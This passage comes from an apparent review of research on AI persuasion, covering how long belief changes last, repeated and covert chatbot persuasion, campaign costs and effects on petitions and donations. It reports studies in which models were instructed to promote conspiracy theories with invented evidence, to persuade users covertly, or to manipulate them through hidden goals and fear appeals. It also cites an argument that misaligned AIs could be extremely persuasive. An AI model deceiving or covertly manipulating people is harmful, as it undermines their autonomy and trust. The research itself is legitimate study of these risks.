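In the 2024 experiment, belief in conspiracy theories was as low two months later as right after the conversation. In the British experiments on policy issues, about 60% of the change had disappeared after one month. None of the experiments described so far tracked both kinds of belief in the same people, so anyone explaining the difference has to compare studies that also differed in their participants and calculations.

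### Measurement and samples

Differences in calculation may explain some of the gap, because the British figures allow for drift in the controls' ratings and the 2024 figure of almost 100% does not. But closing the gap would take a lot of drift. The controls' belief would have had to fall by about 10 points, with nobody arguing against it, for the 16.8-point effect to have shrunk to 40% of its size.

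The samples also differed. In the conspiracy experiments, people named a theory of their own and typically rated it above 80 out of 100. The British participants discussed issues that the researchers had chosen, and some had probably never given them much thought. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes a common model of survey answers, in which an answer depends on the balance of arguments a person has accepted and how recently each came to mind. On this model, someone without a settled view will answer largely from what the chatbot just wrote, then move back toward their earlier answer as they remember other considerations. This is a plausible reason for changes in policy attitudes to fade faster. A direct test would compare how long changes last in people who had thought a lot about an issue beforehand and in people who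 hadn't.

### Facts and values

Research on human persuasion gives little support for the idea that corrections of factual claims last longer than changes of opinion about policy. Corrections should last longer if another explanation is right, which is that people keep the facts they have learned, while their values pull their policy opinions back to where they started.

Coppock and another team tested fact-checks in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election. Their article reported that 66% of the effect on factual beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3% and withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The old percentages came from an earlier version of the analysis, and the only statistical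 support for the two-week claim came from code that used answers from the wrong survey. The interval around the 34.3% runs from −7% to 76%, so anywhere from none to about three quarters of the effect may have lasted.

Individual fact-checks also differed from the average. The team tracked the effects of six fact-checks for more than two weeks. Five had a clear effect at first, but only one still did at the end. It was a correction about whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about children's separation from their parents, and its effect had barely faded. With only six fact-checks and noisy estimates, chance could easily produce one lasting effect, even if nothing about that claim was special.

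The op-ed experiments were about opinions, and their effects lasted at least as well. The larger one had 3,571 participants, a figure corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which changes none of the paper's conclusions. Each participant read either nothing or one of five published op-eds on subjects such as Amtrak, a flat tax and Wall Street. The op-eds moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by a similar amount, 9 points.

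According to the World Economic Forum (2018), about half of the op-eds' effect had faded after 10 days, but little more had faded by day 30. The policy experiments with AI seem to show the same quick loss followed by a plateau. In the 10-day survey, Coppock and colleagues gave about half the respondents a separate distracting experiment, in case people were simply remembering their earlier answers.

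Compared with these results, the British chatbot's 36% to 42% after a month looks ordinary. The unusual result is the one for conspiracy theories.

Some changes that have little to do with facts have also lasted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* reported a gain in humility that had not detectably faded after two weeks. Conversations between people have reduced prejudice for months, as described below.

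The distinction between facts and values is more useful for predicting how large a change will be than how long it will last. In the fact-check experiments, fact-checks changed factual beliefs about 13 times as much as they changed feelings towards the people and institutions involved. For example, someone can accept that a story about a politician is false and still dislike the politician almost as much as before. The ratio of 13 comes from corrected figures; the published figures implied a ratio of 55 because the code included people who had never seen the claim.

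### Depth of thought

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, is a well-known psychological theory of why some persuasion lasts. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People who have the motivation and ability to do this take the "central route", where their opinion depends on how good they find the arguments. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or how many arguments there are. The model predicts that changes made through the central route last longer and resist counterarguments better, because the person has connected the new view to other things they know.

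A conversation with an AI could encourage either route. Writing out their reasons and reading a reply should make people think. But a chatbot that instantly answers with 300 words may leave them little time to think, and the number of claims may impress people who don't evaluate them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

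For this reason, the researchers thought that the AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, who wrote shorter messages and wrote them more slowly. They did not find faster fading, but their retention figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence against the model, and the figures don't show how deeply anyone was thinking.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested whether an AI tutor or a textbook was better at correcting common myths. The tutor worked better at first, but its lead had shrunk two months later because its users lost more of their initial gains, while the textbook's smaller effect was fairly stable. The paper suggests that the tutor made the explanations so easy to follow that people accepted them without rethinking much, or that the effect of any single lesson wears off.

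A shrinking lead is weak evidence of shallow thinking, because the lead would shrink even if both methods kept the same share of their effect. If the conversation and the written message in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had both kept 40% of their effect, for example, the conversation's lead would have shrunk by 1.7 points, which is within the interval around the estimated loss. The textbook's stability is more suggestive, since it implies different rates of decay.

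The best-known example of lasting persuasion between people is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter and asks about the voter's experiences. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) describes a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose an earlier canvassing study as fake. A conversation of about 10 minutes that encouraged people to take others' perspectives reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

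This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since imagining someone else's position takes effort. People might also change their minds, and stay changed, because they feel heard. *Listen for a change*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, tested whether listening adds anything to persuasion. Nearly 1,500 Americans took part in 10-minute video conversations, in which the researchers varied what the persuader said and how well the persuader listened (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Does Listening Really Change Minds*). Personal stories about undocumented immigrants shifted attitudes, and the effect lasted at least five weeks (*Being a 'good listener' won't help you change another person's mind*). Good listening made people think better of the persuader but did not make the stories more persuasive.

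Feeling heard is therefore unlikely to be why the effects last. The result also shows that a good story can change beliefs for weeks without the large amount of evidence a chatbot provides. The story may have worked by making people think harder, but that is still a guess.

### What the conspiracy conversations needed

The experiments in *Just the Facts* tried to find out why AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs. In the first, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the 2024 conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell from before to after each version. There was no untreated group for comparison.

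| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Focal belief worded without the participant's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
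| Belief rated before participants described their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The brief version used about half as many words as the original and made a third fewer claims, but it was not detectably less effective. The experiment could have missed moderate differences between versions, so some of the other features may help a little.

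The second experiment tested whether a conversation was needed to lower belief. Some participants received a single message from GPT-5.2, written to answer their own reasons for believing the theory. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the message lowered belief by 10.3 points more, and the full conversation lowered it by 13.1 points more. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%).

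Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence or cited credible sources. Building rapport and telling stories made no detectable difference. These findings are correlational, but they are consistent with the experiment.

Neither experiment had a follow-up, so these results explain the immediate effect but only suggest why the change might last. A person who has learned a good answer to their main reason for believing a theory may still remember that answer two months later, whereas a pleasant feeling about the chatbot would probably have worn off.

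This explanation is hard to reconcile with changes in policy views, which mostly fade even though evidence also seems to drive them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. If evidence were enough to make a change last, far more than 14% of the AI's effect should have remained.

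The kind of evidence may matter more than the amount. The policy effects grew with the number of claims, while the conspiracy conversations worked about as well with a third fewer claims. Someone who believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to wave may need only to learn that a rod held it out, which is easier to remember than 37 claims about a policy. This is speculation, but recontacting the people who received a single tailored message would be an inexpensive way to begin testing it.

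### Arguments from the other side

Changes in policy attitudes may fade because people keep encountering the opposing arguments. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will soon hear the other side again, in the news or from friends, while someone who gives up a conspiracy theory about the moon landing may not hear about it for months.

This could explain why the fact-checks lost half their effect in a week, since they took place during an election campaign. It could also explain why more than half of the chatbots' effects disappeared within about six weeks for vaccines and climate change. The scientific evidence on both is heavily one-sided, but people still argue about them in public. If this explanation is right, how long a change lasts depends more on whether the public dispute continues than on how one-sided the evidence is.

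Deep canvassing about transgender rights is an exception, because its effect lasted at least three months even though Americans were arguing about the issue in 2016. Antisemitic theories also have many active promoters, yet belief in them stayed well below its starting level in the experiment by Rabb and colleagues.

The follow-ups to the experiments after the attempt on Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk covered other events. Had they covered the same ones, they could have provided a good test, since theories about both were spreading when people talked to the AI. Costello and colleagues did find that the AI could lower belief when it had little evidence to offer. In the Trump conversations, the share of its sentences devoted to evidence and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories, and the share urging caution while so much was unknown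 was 7.2 points higher.

The researchers suggest that these beliefs may not yet be firmly held, which would make them easier to change. That might also make them easier to change back when people hear another rumour.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* provides direct evidence that a change in belief can disappear within minutes when someone argues against it. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. When it argued for the theory, GPT-4o with its usual safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points, nearly as much as the version without them.

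Results varied more among newer models. When the researchers told them to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. In another experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its effect to 4.6 points. GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out context.

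Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. Next, they talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. After this correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending below where it had started in both.

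This shows that AI-induced false beliefs can be reversed, but the conditions were unusually favourable to correction. The correction came immediately and answered the exact claims each person had just read. It also included an admission that the AI had probably misled them, which alone may have reversed much of the change in belief. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled is unlikely to get any of this.

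It would have been unethical to let participants go home believing invented evidence, so researchers corrected it first. A survey a month later would have measured only the effect of that correction. How long false beliefs caused by AI last therefore remains largely unmeasured.

The two-month result for debunking is a poor guide to how long other belief changes last, because what people read and hear afterward can reinforce a change or undo it. Someone who stops believing that the earth is flat will find support for the new view in nearly every book and website, while someone who starts believing it will be contradicted constantly. The exception is a new believer who seeks out others who share the belief, which could make it stronger.

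Some of the experiments' results hint that the false beliefs were tentative. In the first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory when the AI argued for it, while 16% moved that far away from it when the AI argued against it. In the fourth, people who had heard the case for a theory were not much more willing to post in support of it on social media, though they may have been worried about their reputation. But people in the first experiment trusted the AI more after it had misled them, so they had little reason to check its claims.

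Researchers could learn more without leaving anyone with a harmful belief. They could have an AI argue for false claims about something trivial, such as the origin of a word, and wait a month before telling participants the truth. This wouldn't show how long belief in a political conspiracy lasts.

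## Repeated conversations and everyday chatbot use

Nearly all of the experiments so far gave people one conversation on a subject and no more before the follow-up. But many people use chatbots every day, and a second conversation could restore any belief change that faded after the first. Repeated conversations might therefore sustain a change that would not last after only one.

### How much repetition could add

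Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by d percentage points, and a share r of the total effect survives until the next one. Take d as 10 and r as 0.4, which is close to the one-month retention in the British experiments. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation and fades to 4 before the second, which brings it up to 14. The third brings it to 15.6 and the fourth to 16.2. After n conversations the effect is

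d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

This approaches d ÷ (1 − r), or 16.7 points. It then falls to 6.7 points before each new conversation.

Monthly repetition therefore raises the peak by only two thirds, although the person never fully returns to their original opinion. More frequent conversations raise the peak further because less of the effect fades between them. The first row of the table uses the 14% retention that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months. The last row assumes that an effect with 40% left after a month fades by the same proportion each day, leaving 81% after a week.

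| Time between conversations | Share that survives (r) | Effect just after a conversation | Effect just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to ten months | 0.14 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| One month | 0.40 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| One week | 0.81 | 52.6 | 42.6 |

The last row can't be right for most people, because someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale has only 40 points left to move. The model assumes effects add up without limit and nobody gets bored or annoyed. It also leaves out opponents who respond with their own chatbots, though r already reflects the ordinary opposing messages people hear between surveys.

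A more realistic assumption is that each conversation closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the AI's position. If that distance starts at 50 points and each conversation closes a fifth of it, the first conversation still adds 10 points, but belief change now peaks at about 15 points with monthly conversations and 28 with weekly ones.

The simple model could also underestimate the total effect. Its total levels off only because it assumes that each conversation's effect eventually fades completely. If 14% of each effect were permanent, as the British results might suggest, every conversation would add a permanent 1.4 points, and the total would keep growing as long as new conversations had the same effect as the first. Later conversations would probably have less effect, since the AI would run out of new arguments. Measuring how the effects add up would require randomly assigning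 people to one, four or eight conversations on the same issue, which none of the studies below did.

### People who talked to an AI again and again

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few interactions are unlikely to change strongly held views, so researchers may need to study many interactions over long periods. However, one conversation in the conspiracy experiments shifted the views of people who had rated their belief above 80. There is still little evidence on the effects of many conversations.

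The closest study is *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2025, 770 Italians each had four conversations with the same AI model, a week apart, about one subject: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every conversation, they rated how strong their initial arguments were and how much the AI had changed their views.

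People who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, yet many reported that the conversations had changed their views considerably. They may have found the AI's points interesting without changing their minds, or simply been polite. Asking people whether a chatbot has influenced them seems to be a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after the conversations.

The study can't show that repetition fails to persuade. Participants didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation, so any immediate drop would have been missed. The study also had no control group that went without AI conversations. The website encouraged people to challenge the AI, with ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" in the first three rounds, which may have made participants harder to persuade.

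The title also overstates the evidence. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more reported more opinion change, but did not randomly vary trust. People who like AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their opinions.

Repetition might also work indirectly, by making people trust the chatbot more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the model had access to earlier conversations or a profile drawn from a survey. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had this information.

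That suggests time with people may matter more for persuasion than data about them. However, the researchers excluded anyone who missed a session, which probably removed some people who disliked the AI. They also didn't test whether people who felt closer to the model were easier to persuade.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The study measured outcomes in people's social lives, not their political beliefs, but a similar experiment could separate the effect of a persuasive AI from the effect of talking to any AI for three weeks.

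### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The first large test of political persuasion in everyday chatbot use was *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second and third groups got an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

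| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The last column shows percentages of people, while the British figures are points on an opinion scale, so the two aren't comparable. On the standardised measure, one overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

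The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce it. Even so, the covert effect was almost certainly much smaller than the overt one.

Explaining the gap requires knowing how often people brought up the policy, which the abstract doesn't include. Most requests to a chatbot are about other things, and the covert version could argue only when people gave it an opening. The average effect is the share of people who did so multiplied by the effect on those people. The table shows what an average of 0.034 would imply.

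| Share of users who brought up the policy | Average effect on those users, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If only one user in ten raised the policy, covert persuasion worked about as well on those users as an overt conversation did, and the overall effect was small because the other nine never discussed it. If everyone raised it, covert persuasion hardly works. In the first case, the small overall effect would not be very reassuring, because a less restrained chatbot could raise the policy itself.

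The comparison also depends on when the effects were measured, but the abstract gives no measurement dates and mentions no later follow-up of the overt conversation. If participants answered straight after the overt conversation, its 0.36 is an immediate effect, while some of the covert persuasion would already have had weeks to fade. If 40% of the overt effect remained after a month, it would be 0.14, still about four times the covert effect. If only 14% remained, as in the longer British follow-up, it would be 0.05, which would be hard to distinguish from the covert effect.

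### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a convincing reason not to multiply a survey effect by the number of chatbot users. A 21-point shift among people assigned to a debate is not a sound forecast for people who opened a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

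The finding is less convincing as a general conclusion about risk, because the experiment tested only one policy and one cautious strategy. People may rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy in an ordinary week but often ask about the candidates in the week before an election.

Other experiments suggest that covert influence can work well when people are already dealing with the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, about three times the share expected by chance. But most people don't care much which e-book they get, and changing a political opinion is harder.

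*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article by PsyPost, describes experiments on more political topics, in which people wrote about an issue with a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Their attitudes moved toward that side, while a control group's did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

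These results suggest that Kalla's covert chatbot was more likely limited by too few chances to bring up the subject than by people's resistance. This evidence is indirect because the tasks presented the subject to everyone. Data on how many relevant conversations each user had, and on the effect among those who had several, would be much better evidence.

If the persuasive conversation came after weeks of ordinary use, people already knew the chatbot and may have trusted it, which could partly explain the large overt effect of 21 points. A better model or an issue on which people had weak opinions could also have contributed. Testing whether familiarity mattered would require another group that had the same conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

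### What it costs to start a conversation

Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, but survey experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of getting voters to receive a message.

The first experiment was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some of the 5,198 participants discussed this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the lower fees, and others watched an unrelated video. Averaged over three questions on a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points at first and 0.206 points five weeks later. The teacher's video moved opinion about as much both times.

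That is a retention of 57%, higher than in the political experiments described earlier. But on the question about fees alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks, a retention of 38%. Whether more than half of the effect lasted therefore depends on which of these two reasonable scoring methods is used.

Chen and colleagues used the 5-point figure to estimate the cost per voter who stays persuaded. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, first for no payment and then for $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

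| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper only because of the third column, where the researchers assumed that an advertisement is 1% as effective in real life as in a survey and a chatbot is 100% as effective. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. Using the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their survey effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

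Chen and colleagues say the calculation is meant to estimate bounds, and they acknowledge that it may be too favorable to the chatbot. They noticed that participants from Prolific were more willing to engage with it than those from Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that study participants may see an AI as more neutral than voters would see a campaign's chatbot.

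Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and, on the generous assumption about effectiveness, 57,000 votes.

Models have become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not affect the 99% who never start the conversation.

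A company that already runs a popular chatbot can reach its users without advertising. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbot in March 2025. If the 1-point covert effect is real and applied to all of them, it would change the answers of about 1.2 million people. Those users are spread over many countries, and a 1-point shift on one policy doesn't mean a 1-point shift in an election, but a small average effect can still matter with an audience that large.

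### Missing effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Some influence would be expected if AI systems out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but Democrats beat the polls in key races by about four points. When one campaign used an AI chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% of them replied.

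Foreign influence campaigns don't seem to have done better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", on people who have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views strongly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep seeing relatively little political news however much they use AI, so lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

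The response rates support this argument well. The election results support it less, because an effect of the likely size would have been too small to show up in them. If support had risen by 13 points among the voters who answered the campaign's chatbot, as it did in the experiment on college fees, it would have risen by only 0.2 points across all the voters the chatbot contacted. A poll with a four-point error could not detect that. AI-generated advertisements are also weak evidence about the power of conversation, because they aren't conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using AI texts mainly to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

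It is also doubtful that people in experiments generally hold weak views. Participants in the British policy experiments may have held them, but the conspiracy experiments recruited committed believers, and visitors to debunkbot.com argued with the AI without being paid.

AI appears to have persuaded people outside a survey in at least one case. Researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that these comments changed more minds than those of human users. The experiment ended early, and in *How Far Did They Go?* Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the tactics the AI accounts had used. This is an exception to the claim that AI persuasion does not work outside surveys, but the forum's users had asked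 for an argument, unlike a campaign chatbot's audience.

Another reply, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, accepts that attention is scarce today but argues that this may not protect people from a much more capable AI. Such a system, it argues, could influence someone's allies and nearly all the information they see, and people might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. Kalla's experiment doesn't test this, because the chatbot couldn't control participants' friends, news or social media.

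*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes a related exception to its reassuring forecast, warning that states that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the models. Such a state could influence people without getting them interested in politics, as long as they kept asking the chatbot questions and asked about politics more often than Kalla's participants may have done.

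## One-time actions compared with lasting beliefs

Repeated conversations matter most when someone has to stay persuaded. If a person has to act only once, the persuasion needs to last only until then. A donor who later regrets a gift has still given the money, and a voter who changes their mind after the election can't take back their ballot.

One-time compliance means doing something once because someone asked, whether or not the belief behind it lasts. Someone might sign up for a gym because the salesperson was convincing, then lose interest within a week. People can also hold a belief for years without acting on it, such as being sure they should write a will but never writing one.

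Demand effects also matter less for actions. If participants move a belief slider to please the researchers, the study records a change of mind that didn't happen. A donation made for the same reason is still a donation, so the motive matters only for predicting what people would do when no researcher is watching.

### The donation experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a real action, donating to charity, in the fourth study of the paper in which AI out-argued champion debaters. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Each of the 2,888 participants had one text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The persuasive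 conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes.

Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's lead of 14.7 points came mainly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

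About four and a half months later, the team gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0), about 10% of its original lead, though the interval includes values up to about a third of that original lead.

This doesn't show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on attitudes. If 14% of the AI's effect had lasted, as in the attitude experiments, about 3 points would have remained. That is smaller than the margin of error on the AI's effect, which was almost 5 points even with the full original sample.

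It is also unclear whether people's beliefs lasted, because the follow-up measured another action. Someone could still think Save the Children spends its money well but feel they had already given enough. The experiment is good evidence that a conversation can produce a donation without a large increase in later giving, but only indirect evidence that the belief behind the donation faded.

The charity keeps the first donations whatever the donors think now. An extra 21 pence from each of the 1,528 people who talked with the AI comes to about £325.

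### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that were more political and controversial than donating to a children's charity, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and work for asylum seekers. Most then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling.

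To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

| Action | September 2025 experiment | March 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Donated part of their bonus to the organisation | +4.9 points of the bonus | Not measured |
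| Sent charity money to the organisation and not elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Clicked repeatedly to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the increase in clicks was no longer significant without one petition about child poverty. The effect on donations was much smaller than in the Save the Children experiment, perhaps because the AI's main task was to get a signature.

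### Whether changing minds predicts changing actions

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

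These correlations are based on only eight strategies, so a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation in signing for attitudes to predict. And the correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the people who signed were the ones who had changed their minds.

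The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the 2026 experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition and the worst for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act, or leading them through increasingly specific commitments, produced more signatures. Letting the AI choose from all the strategies was most effective. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more changed attitudes more but did not collect more signatures.

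In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on actions were concentrated among those who already did. This suggests that a seven-minute conversation can lead a supporter to sign without believing anything new, or make a sceptic more sympathetic without leading them to sign. Because the supporter's beliefs change little, a later survey of attitudes might find no lasting effect even though the signature is still on the petition.

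Actions and attitudes can also change together. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which the researchers considered highly effective. A conversation with an AI raised donations to the foundation by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a written message raised them by 28.7%. The conversation also changed moral attitudes. Facts may have been more useful here because people were choosing between charities and the AI could tell them which did more good per dollar.

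### Differences between subjects

Whether people act on a changed belief seems to depend on the subject and on the action. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a version that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others talked with a version that had the same goal but no such instructions. A comparison group read cards that also argued for one side.

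| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Action without payment | Action involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed them more | More people willing to sign a petition | No significant difference in donations |
| Finance | AI changed them more | No significant difference in asking for an adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Health | Mixed, but the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences | No significant difference in asking for an adviser | No significant difference in paying for a supplement |

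In the health results, beliefs changed without a detectable change in action. The policy results are harder to interpret, because Akbulut and colleagues always offered people a petition that matched their final opinion. People the AI had not persuaded could not sign a petition for its side, so the measure of action partly depended on belief.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *Whale You Go Green?* that attitudes and actions did not always change together. They had 576 Americans talk with an animated whale, an imitation of Greta Thunberg, an imitation of Emma Watson, an unnamed woman or a text chatbot, or have no conversation. All four talking characters led people to choose products with less packaging more often in a simulated shop, but only the whale significantly improved their general environmental attitudes. None of the conversations, including those with the whale, made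 people more willing to donate or to share information about climate change.

Two months later, people in the whale group still chose about 0.7 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had not had a conversation. The donation experiment, by contrast, found no detectable later effect. But half of the whale study's participants were missing at the two-month follow-up, nobody in the shop spent any money, and some participants may have talked with the whale again in between.

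### Acting without being convinced

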